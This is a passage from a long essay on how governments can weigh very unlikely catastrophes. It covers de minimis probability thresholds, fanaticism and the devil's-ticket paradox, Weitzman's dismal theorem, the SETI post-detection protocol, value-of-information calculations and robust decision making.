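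Some of the dispute comes from confusing a single story with a whole class of events. If 10,000 stories could each lead to the same kind of disaster, and each had a one-in-a-million chance, the disaster would have about a 1% chance. A planner can therefore be very sceptical of each story about an engineered disease and still take engineered diseases seriously.

It seems best to start from how often the most similar known events have happened, and to adjust that rate only for a stated reason, such as a plausible mechanism or a failed safeguard. If people can't agree on which events are similar, the estimate should be a wide range. The planner should then check whether the decision changes within that range.

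### How precise the number has to be

A planner often needs to know only whether the probability is above or below the point at which a measure pays for itself. The food plan described near the start cost £5 million a year and would save 2% of £200 billion, or £4 billion, if the eruption happened. It breaks even at a yearly probability of

£5 million ÷ £4 billion = 1 in 800.

The imaginary ice core gave a range from 1 in 300 to 1 in 1,150, which is too wide to settle the matter. A cheaper plan that achieved the same saving for £500,000 a year would break even at 1 in 8,000. The whole range is well above that, so the government could approve the cheaper plan without waiting for a better estimate.

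An estimate within a factor of five is usually enough to place a risk on the British risk register, where each likelihood band is about that wide. Choosing between two expensive programmes may require more precision, which can justify paying for more research. For many speculative risks, analysts cannot estimate the probability even to the nearest power of ten. Whether to take a precaution then depends more on its cost, and on whether a risk can be too unlikely to count at all.

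## Whether a risk can be too unlikely to count

A de minimis threshold is a probability below which people treat a risk as zero. The name comes from *de minimis non curat lex*, a legal maxim meaning that the law doesn't concern itself with trifles. Many people use one without thinking about it, for example when they ignore the risk of a fatal car accident, a case given by the philosopher Martin Smith. Britain's rule against assessing emergencies with a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000 was an official threshold of this kind.

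### The case for a threshold

Officials don't have time to investigate every disaster that someone can invent. *Thinking long-term, vast and slow*, a page on the blog of Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, considers the risk that somebody summons an army of demons and ends the world. An official who gave this a probability of exactly zero could never change their mind, even if the demons arrived. Some people also believe in demons, and they might know something the official doesn't. But if the official moved just 1% of the way towards a firm believer's view, the estimate would rise to about 1%, far too high to ignore. The same reasoning would then require the official to investigate other conspiracy theories too.

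The size of an imagined harm can make the problem worse. Suppose an official gives a story about the end of the world a one-in-a-trillion chance each year. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 0.008 deaths a year, which would make the story a low priority. But the storyteller could also count everyone who might live in the future. Sandberg cites an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that extinction could prevent more than 10⁴⁶ future lives, which would raise the expected loss to more than 10³⁴ lives a year. The story would then outrank every flood and pandemic on the register, and an equally unlikely story involving 10⁴⁷ lives could outrank it in turn.

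Sandberg doubts there is an exact cut-off. Ignoring any chance below 1 in 10 billion would mean accepting less than one expected death among people alive today, but counting future people would lower the limit to 1 in 10⁴⁶. He suggests starting with the most probable risks and dismissing the stranger ones in groups. Analysts could ask what would have to happen for the world to end in a certain way, and how likely those conditions are, instead of examining every story.

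American regulators use many thresholds, as Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, describes. These are some of them.

| Regulator | Cut-off | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workplace safety agency | Well below 1 in 1,000 | A worker's added chance of cancer from a lifetime of exposure |
| Environmental agency | 1 in 1 million | Added lifetime chance of cancer for the person most exposed to an air pollutant |
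| Nuclear regulator | About 1 in 2 million | Yearly chance that a reactor accident quickly kills an average person living nearby |

Adler argues that a perfectly rational official with unlimited time would have no use for such tests. Real officials might find them useful, because a test that saves a lot of work could be worth a few mistakes. But Adler found no good way to work out which thresholds save enough work to justify the mistakes they cause.

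### How dividing events changes the answer

A threshold for single events gives different answers depending on how planners divide the possibilities. Suppose they list a thousand unrelated disasters, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. The chance that at least one happens is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

a year, or nearly 10% a decade. If the cut-off were 1 in 50,000, planners would drop all thousand.

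Planners could even end up ignoring the magnitude-7 eruption this way. Its yearly chance is about 1 in 550, but if a thousand volcanoes shared that chance equally, each would have a chance of about 1 in 550,000. A planner who considered the volcanoes one at a time would ignore them all. Using a shorter period has a similar effect, since the chance on any one day is about 1 in 200,000.

Regulators face the problem that small risks from many chemicals can add up. According to a discussion published by the National Academies, people would find little comfort in knowing that no single chemical in their water posed a yearly cancer risk above 1 in 10 million if the water contained hundreds of such chemicals.

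The philosopher Martin Peterson considered several ways to set a threshold in 2002. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, explain why he rejected three of them:

- **A fixed number.** Any number is arbitrary. It is hard to see why someone should ignore a risk of 1 in a million but not one that is 0.001% higher.
- **The natural level.** Some natural risks are serious, such as the radioactive gas radon, and some artificial risks have no natural equivalent.
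- **Harm that nobody can detect.** Suppose a chemical kills five people in every thousand. If the disease is otherwise unknown, doctors can identify the victims. If it already kills about a hundred in every thousand, the extra five disappear among random variations, but they are just as dead.

Peterson preferred a vague limit. People can recognise a heap without being able to say exactly how many grains make one, and in the same way they could agree that a probability of 1 in a trillion is negligible without agreeing about 1 in a million.

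Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that even a vague threshold has to depend on how many people face the risk. If a chemical gives each person a 1 in a million chance of death, the chance that anyone dies in a town of 10,000 people is about 1%, so the town council might ignore it. If 500 such towns did the same, about five people would die, and the chance of at least one death would be over 99%. An almost certain death is not negligible, so it seems officials should apply the threshold to the whole population. But they would then have to include future people and other chemicals that companies might introduce, which is too much for anyone to calculate, so the threshold would no longer save them any work.

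The risk analyst Joseph Fiksel proposed setting the threshold by expected loss instead of probability, which would stop planners from dropping an event just because it was rare. But Lundgren and Stefánsson think their objections still apply, because small expected losses also add up.

They also object to ignoring small risks completely. Suppose two paints for a playground are identical, except that one very slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition. A committee that ignored the risk would have no reason to prefer the safer paint, even if it cost nothing extra. If the committee used small risks only to break ties, it would choose the safer paint when the prices were equal, but it would refuse to pay even a penny more for it.

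### Attempts to repair the threshold

One proposed fix is to use abnormality instead of probability to decide whether a risk can be ignored. Martin Smith calls an outcome abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A very late bus would need one, such as a breakdown, but a good poker hand can just be luck.

This solves one version of the division problem. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 15,000, and a house has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing each of two types of asbestos. Each type falls below the threshold, but the chance of finding one or the other is 1 in 10,000, which is above it. Abnormality doesn't add up this way, because finding one or the other is exactly as abnormal as finding the less abnormal of the two.

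But abnormal events can be common or extremely harmful. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis*, give the example of radon, whose most dangerous levels are also the most abnormal. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers their objections and suggests modifications. For wild cards, though, abnormality seems a worse guide than probability, because a disaster on a new scale usually needs a special explanation.

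Other researchers would consider how much is known about a risk. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) report in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* that Terje Aven and a colleague, Seif, defend thresholds as useful in practice. But even well-understood small risks can add up to a large one.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that ignoring a small degree of belief, which reflects uncertainty about the world, is easier to defend than ignoring a small objective chance, such as the odds of winning a lottery. If the evidence for a scenario is too weak to tell a probability of one in a trillion from zero, treating it as zero may be reasonable. But if the evidence can't rule out 1 in 1,000 either, it supports zero no better than the higher number.

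### When a tiny chance beats a certainty

Without a threshold, it isn't obvious what stops tiny probabilities from dominating every decision. Some philosophers accept that nothing does. Their view, known as fanaticism, is that any chance of a good outcome, however small, is better than a guaranteed benefit if the outcome is good enough. For disasters, this implies that a tiny chance of a terrible enough catastrophe is worse than a smaller one that is certain to happen.

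*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes a choice between two ways to donate $2,000. One is to buy mosquito nets that would certainly save one life. The other is to fund research with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of allowing infinitely many people to live happily in the far future, running on an exotic kind of computer. Multiplying value by probability favours the research, and would still favour it if the nets saved a billion lives.

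Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson doubts their intuitions because people handle small probabilities badly. Mock jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong as when the chance was 1 in a million. He also cites the insurance experiment by McClelland and colleagues, although many people in it overreacted to a 1% risk instead of ignoring it. People who make both kinds of mistake are poor judges of a chance as small as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

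#### The volcano rescue

In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk bases an argument on saving lives. A volcano threatens one person on a small island and four on a large one. A captain has time to try only one island, and is certain to reach the small one but has only a one-in-three chance of reaching the large one.

Now suppose the captain doesn't know who is where, and each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. Going there gives everyone a 1/5, or 3/15, chance of rescue. Heading for the large island gives everyone a

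4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15

chance, so all five should want the captain to try it. Kowalczyk argues that the large island must still be the better choice when the captain does know who is where, because the same number of people would live or die in each case.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. If *n* people are on the small island, *m* are on the large one, and the chance of reaching the large one is *p*, then heading for it is better whenever *pm* is greater than *n*. However small *p* is, a large enough population makes the attempt worthwhile. Someone could object that identities matter, because a person known to be on the small island would lose a certain rescue. Kowalczyk's argument works only if that loss is no worse than the same loss to a stranger.

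Kowalczyk also explains why people can reasonably distrust particular long shots. Suppose an expert says that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. The expected number saved is 1.25, slightly better than saving one person for certain. But if the expert's probability could be wrong by just 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25.

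### The devil's tickets

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that every way of handling such gambles has a serious drawback. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. This seems a good trade, so the devil keeps offering more, each for ten times as many years with 99.9% of the previous chance of working. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person almost certainly dies that night.

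There are only three kinds of theory about these trades:

- **Reckless theories** accept the final ticket. Fanaticism is another name for roughly this position.
- **Timid theories** refuse a trade somewhere along the way, even though the prize could be as large as anyone liked and the extra risk tiny.
- **Non-transitive theories** say that every ticket is better than the one before, but that the last isn't better than the first.

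A timid theory is easiest to defend if value has an upper limit, so that a person who already expects billions of happy years has little more to gain. But such a limit can make a decision depend on events it couldn't affect. If the universe already contained enough happy people in distant galaxies, its value would be close to the limit, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would hardly improve it. Beckstead and Thomas find such limits even less plausible for harm. At some point, a person following a timid theory would refuse to make a disaster a million times smaller if doing so made it very slightly more likely.

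Reckless theories have their own problems. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds one unit to the average, so the average is infinite. But every prize is finite, so the gamble is worth more than anything the player could win from it. Beckstead and Thomas show that all reckless theories face similar paradoxes and also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to a guaranteed finite one.

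Wilkinson accepts recklessness as the least bad option. He admits that people could reject the argument from a series of trades without giving up much, but he thinks other arguments are harder to reject. One is that anyone who rejects fanaticism must let remote events, such as those in ancient Egypt, affect how they rank choices today.

### The price of ignoring tiny probabilities

Ignoring small probabilities is an old way of avoiding fanaticism. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who revived the idea in 2019, thinks people can reasonably choose different thresholds and puts his own at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, one 200-billionth of Buffon's.

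Monton's main argument is that people live only once. Maximising the average result works well over many gambles, but nobody lives long enough for extreme long shots to average out. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so their combined results can average out even if one person's don't. This reply is good for a one-in-a-million chance, which a million people could each take, but much weaker for a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, unless the universe contains infinitely many decision-makers, which Wilkinson thinks is plausible.

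Nicholas Smith (not the Smith who proposed abnormality) argues that nobody can calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so decision rules must allow a margin of error around zero. Wilkinson objects that a rule with this margin would need its own margin of error. If people may ignore anything below a certain threshold, they may ignore anything below twice that threshold, then three times, until they can ignore everything. Smith doesn't set one threshold for all decisions. When a decision has finitely many possible outcomes, he allows the threshold to be lower than the probability of the least likely one, but a threshold that low doesn't rule out fanaticism.

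Any threshold also makes people insensitive to differences below it. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that people become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one with the same ignored probability. A planner who used Buffon's threshold would have no reason to prefer a 1 in a million chance of losing a village to a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing a continent.

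Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, tail discounting, in which the planner considers the probability of an outcome at least as bad, or at least as good, as the one in question, rather than the probability of each event. This helps with the division problem. If a thousand disasters would each kill a million people, and each had a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance, the yearly chance of losing at least a million people would be about 1%, so the planner couldn't ignore them.

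But tail discounting still treats probabilities just above and just below the threshold very differently. It could rank saving one life above saving 10⁸⁰ lives because saving the larger number was a few trillionths of a percent less likely. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure of this kind either leads back to fanaticism or produces circular preferences.

The philosopher Petra Kosonen has studied how ignoring small probabilities can lead to inconsistent decisions. Suppose a reactor operator ignores any risk below 1 in 10,000. The reactor has a 1 in 500 chance of developing a fault, and a fault has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a meltdown. The chance of a meltdown is therefore 1 in 25,000, so the operator refuses to buy a cheap safety valve. If the fault occurs, the chance rises to 1 in 50, and the operator would pay a very high price for the same valve. Kosonen argues that others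 could exploit such a person through a series of trades.

Discounting can also fail when many people each make a small contribution. In one of Kosonen's examples, many defence systems could each try to stop an approaching asteroid. Each has a tiny chance of success, but together they would almost certainly succeed. If every operator ignored their own tiny chance, nobody would try. Partly for this reason, Kosonen thinks discounting small probabilities doesn't defeat the case for protecting the far future, according to a *Summary* of one of her papers.

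Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) looks for a principled way to separate the gambles people should take from those they may refuse, without choosing a probability threshold. It relies on stochastic dominance, a rule that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. People are uncertain about how much good or harm exists elsewhere. As *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* explains, this background uncertainty can keep an extreme long shot from counting as better under the rule, so people may reject it. Ordinary good bets can still be clearly better. The drawback is that the gambles a planner may refuse depend partly on uncertainty about things the planner can't influence.

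### When the expected loss has no limit

Economists met a similar problem while studying climate change. In 2009 Martin Weitzman published what he called the dismal theorem. He argued that, under certain conditions, there is no limit to how much people should give up now to protect future consumption, even if a catastrophe is very unlikely.

The theorem holds only if the value of an extra pound keeps rising without limit as people approach having nothing, and the probability of ever-larger losses falls too slowly to offset this. Statisticians call such a slow fall a fat tail. Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when data are scarce, because a short record can't rule out that the world is much more variable than it has seemed.

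In one common economic model, an extra pound becomes four times as valuable each time people's consumption halves. Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption halves once, and each further halving is a tenth as likely as the one before. The expected value of an extra pound in these disasters, compared with its value today, is

(0.01 × 4) + (0.001 × 16) + (0.0001 × 64) + … ≈ 0.067.

If each further halving is instead half as likely as the one before, the sum becomes

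(0.01 × 4) + (0.005 × 16) + (0.0025 × 64) + … = 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.16 + …

and grows forever. The least likely disasters contribute the most, so the total depends on events that nobody has observed.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that these conditions are quite special. People accept small risks of death for modest benefits, which suggests that they don't consider even the worst outcome infinitely bad. In the second sum, stopping after ten halvings would give a total of about 41, while stopping after twenty would give about 42,000. A limit therefore makes the total finite but doesn't settle how much to spend. Weitzman had also recognised that the answer depended heavily on where the analyst put the limit.

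Nordhaus also tested extreme assumptions in his own model of the climate and economy. The model produced an economic catastrophe only when the climate was very sensitive to carbon dioxide, damage rose very steeply with temperature, and governments did nothing. He argued that governments could learn and change course before the worst happened. This is a reasonable reply for warming that takes decades, but it doesn't help much with an eruption that is over in a day.

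### Why catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

Cost-benefit analysis normally judges each project separately. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that this can go wrong for very large risks, because averting one catastrophe changes the value of averting the others.

Suppose a society would permanently give up half its consumption to avert either of two catastrophes on its own. Averting one is then as good as doubling consumption. In Martin and Pindyck's model, under the same assumption as before about the value of an extra pound, averting both is as good as tripling consumption. The society would therefore give up two-thirds of its consumption to avert both, whereas adding the separate answers would suggest giving up all of it.

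Now suppose each project costs 40% of whatever consumption is left. The table multiplies the benefit by the share of consumption that remains.

| Choice | Benefit | Consumption left | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avert neither | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Avert one | 2 | 60% | 1.20 |
| Avert both | 3 | 36% | 1.08 |

Each project to avert a catastrophe passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but the society does best by averting only one catastrophe. It may have to choose which to avert even if they are equally bad.

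The costs in this example are enormous. If each project cost 0.1% of consumption, averting one catastrophe would score about 2.0 and averting both about 3.0, so the society should pay for both. Most preparations for wild cards cost far less than that. A government can therefore judge a £5 million food plan on its own without much error, but not several programmes that each take a noticeable share of national income.

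### Sunstein's principle for catastrophic harm

Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who described probability neglect, has proposed a precautionary principle for catastrophes. Under its modest form, governments should pay attention to the expected harm from even very unlikely catastrophes. They should include indirect effects, such as panic and economic disruption, which can be larger than the initial damage.

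A stronger form adds a margin of safety, so that governments pay somewhat more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, as households do when they buy insurance. This would also address the problem that averages are a poor guide for a country that might never recover. Sunstein considers a still stronger rule for cases where nobody can assign probabilities, under which governments would pick the choice whose worst outcome was least bad. He thinks this rule makes sense only in limited circumstances, because it can mean giving up a great deal to avoid something that would never have happened.

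All these versions require governments to count the costs and dangers of the precaution itself. The principle doesn't set a margin of safety, so governments would still have to choose one, but they would at least have to defend their choice openly.

### The probabilities planners face

The philosophical puzzles mostly concern probabilities far smaller than those of the wild cards that governments discuss. Britain's old cut-off, a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, is 20 billion times Monton's threshold. Over an eighty-year life, an event at that cut-off has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of happening, and the magnitude-7 eruption has a 14% chance. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, finds that the case for focusing on the very distant future may depend on minuscule probabilities of astronomical benefits, but the case for storing seed before an eruption does not depend on them.

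Planners should also consider the chance that their measure makes a difference, which can be much smaller than the chance of the disaster. A programme that reduced a yearly risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,100 would have about a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the disaster in any given year. That is still two billion times Monton's threshold. Buffon's threshold would exclude the programme, but it would also exclude wearing a seatbelt on any one journey. Kokotajlo (2018) argues similarly in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is hard to find a view that rejects mainstream projects to protect the long-term future without also rejecting seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

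Some imagined disasters, such as a demon army or a collider that destroys the Earth, may be as unlikely as the philosophers' examples. Officials can set these aside when there is no plausible mechanism or when strong physical evidence counts against them. That doesn't justify ignoring a kind of eruption that has left traces in the ice, or a crop disease that has already caused smaller outbreaks. A planner who leaves out a known danger with a yearly chance of 1 in 50,000 needs a different reason, such as that no affordable measure would reduce the harm or that another plan already covers it.

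## Practical ways to decide how much attention an event gets

Before spending hundreds of millions of pounds on an unlikely danger, a government can ask one official to keep track of it, and spend more only if the evidence justifies it. The table gives six steps, roughly in order of cost. Several examples concern the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north and keeps northern Europe's winters mild. Scientists fear that global warming could make it collapse.

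| Step | Rough cost for one event | Real example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name an owner | £5,000 a year | Iceland's National Security Council took on the possible collapse of the Atlantic current in 2025 |
| Choose indicators to watch | £50,000 a year, or millions if nobody collects the data yet | Scientists measure the current with instruments moored across the ocean |
| Write a short plan | £100,000 | Astronomers have agreed how to announce a signal from extraterrestrial intelligence |
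| Run an exercise | £250,000 | Icelandic officials rehearsed the current's collapse in October 2026 |
| Buy an option | £10 million or more | Britain put over £81 million into research on climate tipping points |
| Fund a programme | £100 million a year or more | The United States searches for dangerous asteroids and tests ways to deflect them |

Apart from the £81 million, these costs are guesses for a country of Britain's size. An option here means something a government pays for now, and may never need, so that it can act faster later. Examples include a stockpile and a team of researchers whose skills take years to build.

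The early steps are cheap enough to apply to a long list of events. Suppose a government names 100 wild cards and gives each one an owner, at a total cost of £500,000 a year. It also watches indicators for 40 of them, writes plans for 20 and runs exercises for eight, and each of these three steps adds £2 million. The total is £6.5 million, less than the price of one option. Money is probably less of a limit than the time of ministers and senior officials, who can't attend many exercises.

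An event's owner might spend a few days a year reading new research and then recommend moving the event up or down one step in priority. Governments often leave even this small task undone. In *Gaming Overshoot*, Laybourn, Cox and colleagues (2026) describe exercises on the Atlantic current that they ran for security experts, policymakers and humanitarian workers, and report that they found it unclear who "owns" a risk to the whole Earth system.

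### A short plan for a signal from space

Astronomers have had a plan since 1989 for what to do if they detect extraterrestrial intelligence. Such a discovery might do no harm, so it isn't strictly a wild card as defined here, but the plan shows how much a few pages can settle in advance. The latest version, the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), sets out eight principles in four pages.

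An astronomer who finds a strange signal should first ask other organisations to check it with different instruments. The astronomer doesn't have to announce anything during the checks, but may need to say something to stop rumours. If a signal already in the news turns out to have an ordinary source, the astronomer should promptly say so. Once the investigators agree that the signal is real, they should tell the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General. They should also store the data in at least two places and seek international agreement to keep the signal's radio frequencies clear. Nobody should reply until countries have consulted each other through the United Nations and similar bodies.

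The previous version, from 2010, mainly concerned radio signals. The new one covers any evidence of alien technology, such as laser light or waste heat from enormous structures. Under it, institutions should also protect their researchers, who could face harassment after an announcement. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) gives deepfakes and automated misinformation as reasons for the update, because an unverified claim could now cause confusion or panic very quickly.

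The revision began in 2022 and took about four years, but it can't have cost much. If four academics each gave it a tenth of their time, it would have taken 1.6 years of work, or perhaps £150,000. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that they invited over 350 people to comment on a draft and received 30 replies, most of them favourable. The consultation was therefore narrower than it sounds in the academy's announcement, which describes a process involving more than 350 researchers and practitioners. The academy's committee on the subject later approved the final text in a vote.

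The plan is also voluntary, so someone with a large transmitter could ignore it. Garrett and colleagues chose not to ask institutions to sign it and instead treat it as a responsibility shared by everyone in the field. The plan leaves the procedure for agreeing on a reply to a separate document, and it doesn't cover people who send messages into space before anyone has detected anything.

Even so, a short plan seems about right for this event. False alarms are far more common than real signals, and astronomers can use most of the plan to deal with them, so it may be worth having even if nobody ever finds a real signal. A bigger programme would be hard to design because nobody knows what a signal would contain or how people would need to respond.

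### Questions that place an event

Planners can start by asking how much of an event's expected annual loss a measure could prevent. Sometimes no measure would help. Nobody knows how to protect the Earth from an intense burst of radiation from a nearby exploding star, for example, so it is probably enough to make someone responsible for checking occasionally whether that has changed.

Planners should compare the time they need to prepare with the warning they would get. If manufacturers take two years to build spare transformers and a solar storm gives about a day's warning, a government has to buy the transformers long before any sign of a storm. If farmers need five years to build up a supply of cold-tolerant seed, but the climate would take thirty years to cool, the government can wait, but only if someone would notice the cooling early enough to build up the supply in time.

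General resilience may already prevent part of the loss. If an event has an expected annual loss of £300 million and ordinary reserves would prevent a third of it, a specific plan can reduce only the remaining £200 million. A specific plan is worth more when the usual emergency response would fail or make things worse.

Planners should also ask how much other people have already done about a danger. Suppose the first £1 million a year spent on it cuts the expected loss by 1%, and each doubling of the budget cuts the loss by another percentage point. The next point then costs an extra £1 million a year if the current budget is £1 million, but an extra £64 million if the budget is already £64 million. This is a reason to favour neglected dangers, although a danger may be neglected because nobody has found anything useful to do about it.

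Publicity can make some dangers worse. A detailed public account of how to make a disease more deadly might help an attacker. Suppose a warning led to preparations that cut the damage from an attack by 2%, but also made an attack 5% more likely. The expected loss would then be

1.05 × 0.98 ≈ 1.03

times what it was before, so the warning would do more harm than good. The government could still name an owner, write a plan and run an exercise in private. Secrecy has its own cost, because outsiders can't point out mistakes in a plan they haven't seen. A better compromise might be to publish the preparations, such as vaccine factories, and keep the method of attack secret.

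The next table applies these questions to four events. The answers are rough judgements. The last row gives the most expensive step that seems worth considering for a country with no plans of its own.

| | Magnitude-7 eruption | Extreme solar storm | Engineered pandemic | Signal from space |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss | High | High | Possibly very high | Unknown |
| Warning compared with time to prepare | Much too short | Much too short | Much too short | Long enough, if astronomers check quietly |
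| Can early action help? | Yes, by limiting hunger | Yes, by protecting the grid | Yes, including prevention | A little |
| Covered by general resilience | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| Already done | Very little | Some forecasts and procedures | A lot for natural pandemics | A short plan |
| Could publicity do harm? | Hardly | Hardly | Yes | Yes, if premature |
| Highest step | Option | Option | Programme | Short plan |

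Planners shouldn't combine the answers into a single score, because adding up ratings can produce misleading rankings. Adding ratings of speed and reach, for instance, can put a bank failure above a famine. One answer can also outweigh all the others. For example, if no early action would help, a high expected loss doesn't justify a programme.

### What it is worth to find out more

Planners often don't know whether a danger is merely unlikely or almost impossible. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the yearly probability of a disaster is 1 in 1,000, and a 90% chance that it is 1 in a million. Suppose also that the disaster would cost $10 trillion, and that a programme costing $500 million a year would cut the expected loss by 20%.

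The average yearly probability is

(0.1 × 0.001) + (0.9 × 0.000001) = 0.0001009,

so the expected annual loss is about $1.009 billion. The programme would remove 20% of that, or about $202 million, which is much less than it costs. On this evidence, the government shouldn't fund it.

But the programme would be an excellent purchase if the higher probability were correct.

| True yearly probability | Programme saves each year | After paying $500 million |
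| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2 billion | Gain of $1.5 billion |
| 1 in a million | $2 million | Loss of $498 million |

If researchers could find out which probability was right, the government would fund the programme only in the first case. There is a 10% chance of that, so the information is worth

0.1 × $1.5 billion = $150 million a year

for as long as the programme would run. This is called the value of information, meaning how much better a decision is likely to turn out if someone reduces an uncertainty before making it. Spending $10 million a year on research could therefore make sense even though spending $500 million on preparation doesn't.

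The $150 million is an upper limit, because real studies make mistakes. Suppose a study would correctly report a high probability 80% of the time, and would wrongly report one 10% of the time. It would report a high probability in

(0.1 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 17%

of cases, and would be right in about 47% of those. That is enough to justify the programme, which would then save about $942 million a year on average. The gain after paying for the programme is $442 million, and 17% of that is about $75 million a year. The study is worth half as much as perfect information.

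A weaker study might be worth nothing. Suppose it reported a high probability 60% of the time when the probability was high, and 30% of the time when it was low. A report of high probability would then be right in only 18% of cases. Even after such a report, the programme would save about $365 million, which is less than its cost. The government would turn the programme down whatever the study found, so it would have no reason to pay for the study.

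Before paying for research, planners should therefore ask what result would change their decision. In this example, they would need to be about 25% confident that the higher probability is correct before the programme was worth its cost. If the disaster were a kind of eruption that left clear traces, geologists might be able to provide that confidence, because a 10,000-year record would contain about ten eruptions at the higher rate and almost certainly none at the lower rate. A new technology has no such record, and another survey of experts might barely change planners' confidence.

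The original weights of 10% and 90% are also judgements. If planners gave the higher probability a weight of only 1%, perfect information would be worth $15 million a year instead of $150 million, which could still justify funding a small research team.

A cheap measure may not need the research, as with the £500,000 food plan considered earlier. Here, a plan that cost $200,000 a year and removed just 0.1% of the expected loss would save about $1 million a year on average, so the government could write the plan now while commissioning the study.

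### Planning without probabilities

Some planners think that estimating such uncertain probabilities is a waste of time. *How to think about an uncertain future* (weeatquince, 2020), a post on an effective altruism forum, describes other methods that RAND and the US military developed from the late 1980s. People using them look for plans that work reasonably well in many possible futures instead of predicting which future will happen. According to weeatquince, financial firms also moved away from likelihood scores after the 2008 crisis. The author still considers expected-value calculations useful, especially for comparing very different subjects, but worries that their precise-looking answers mislead people.

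#### Assumption-based planning

In assumption-based planning, people list the assumptions an existing plan depends on. For each one, they ask what could make it false and choose signs that would show it was failing. They then look for actions that would help keep the assumption true and others that would limit the damage if it failed.

Without knowing the probability of a coronavirus pandemic, British planners could have applied this to their scenario for new infectious diseases, which assumed that contact tracing would control an outbreak. They could have asked what would happen if people spread the disease before they felt ill. A growing number of patients with no known contact with an infected person would have been one sign that the assumption was failing. More laboratories would have helped keep the assumption true, and a larger supply of protective equipment would have limited the damage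 if it failed.

The method depends on people noticing their assumptions, which is hardest when the whole group shares them. It also needs an existing plan, so it doesn't help much with an event that nobody has planned for. A long plan may contain hundreds of assumptions, and planners will probably choose which ones to take seriously by judging how likely each is to fail, even if they never write down a number.

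#### Robust decision making

Robust decision making uses a computer model to test plans in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. Analysts look for the conditions in which a plan does badly, change the plan and test it again. They often compare plans by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available choice.

The table gives the total cost, in billions of pounds, of three invented plans for a volcanic eruption. Each total includes the price of the plan and the damage that still occurs.

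| Plan | No eruption | Haze for one year | Haze for three years | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Cold-tolerant seed and trade agreements | 1 | 70 | 200 | 20 |
| Large grain reserve | 20 | 50 | 230 | 30 |

The grain reserve is best if the haze lasts one year, but it runs out if the haze lasts three. The seed and trade agreements are always the best choice or close to it, so a planner who wants to avoid large regret would choose them.

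But the answer depends on which futures the planner includes. Suppose someone adds an invented disaster that would cost £2,000 billion and that only a £50 billion programme of shelters could prevent. The shelters would not help in an eruption, so their largest regret is £150 billion, in the three-year haze. Every other plan now has a regret of more than £1,900 billion. The method would therefore choose the shelters even if the invented disaster were almost impossible.

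weeatquince suggests that puzzles such as Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money by threatening an enormous but almost certainly fictional harm, come from using the wrong decision tool. This example suggests otherwise, because the invented disaster decides the answer precisely when nobody asks how likely it is. Analysts can avoid the problem by asking how probable a future would have to be before they changed their choice. That is sensible, but it brings probabilities back.

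According to the Icelandic Meteorological Office's *Nordic report on the impacts of a AMOC tipping urges stronger mitigation* (2026), governments should adapt to climate change in ways that would work whether or not the Atlantic current known as AMOC collapses. Insulating houses, for example, helps in both hot summers and cold winters. Higher sea defences would help too, since a slower current would raise sea levels along European coasts.

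Measures that help in every future can still be too small for the worst one. Laybourn and colleagues report that participants in their exercises came up with many "no-regret" options but struggled to find actions large enough to prevent a shutdown.

#### Stress tests

A stress test, like Barber's Reference Impact Grid, starts with an organisation's weaknesses. weeatquince describes a version used in finance in which a firm writes two worst-case scenarios for each risk. The first shows the damage with no preparation, and the second shows what remains after the firm has done everything it plans to do. The second is especially useful because senior managers have to say openly that they accept the remaining damage.

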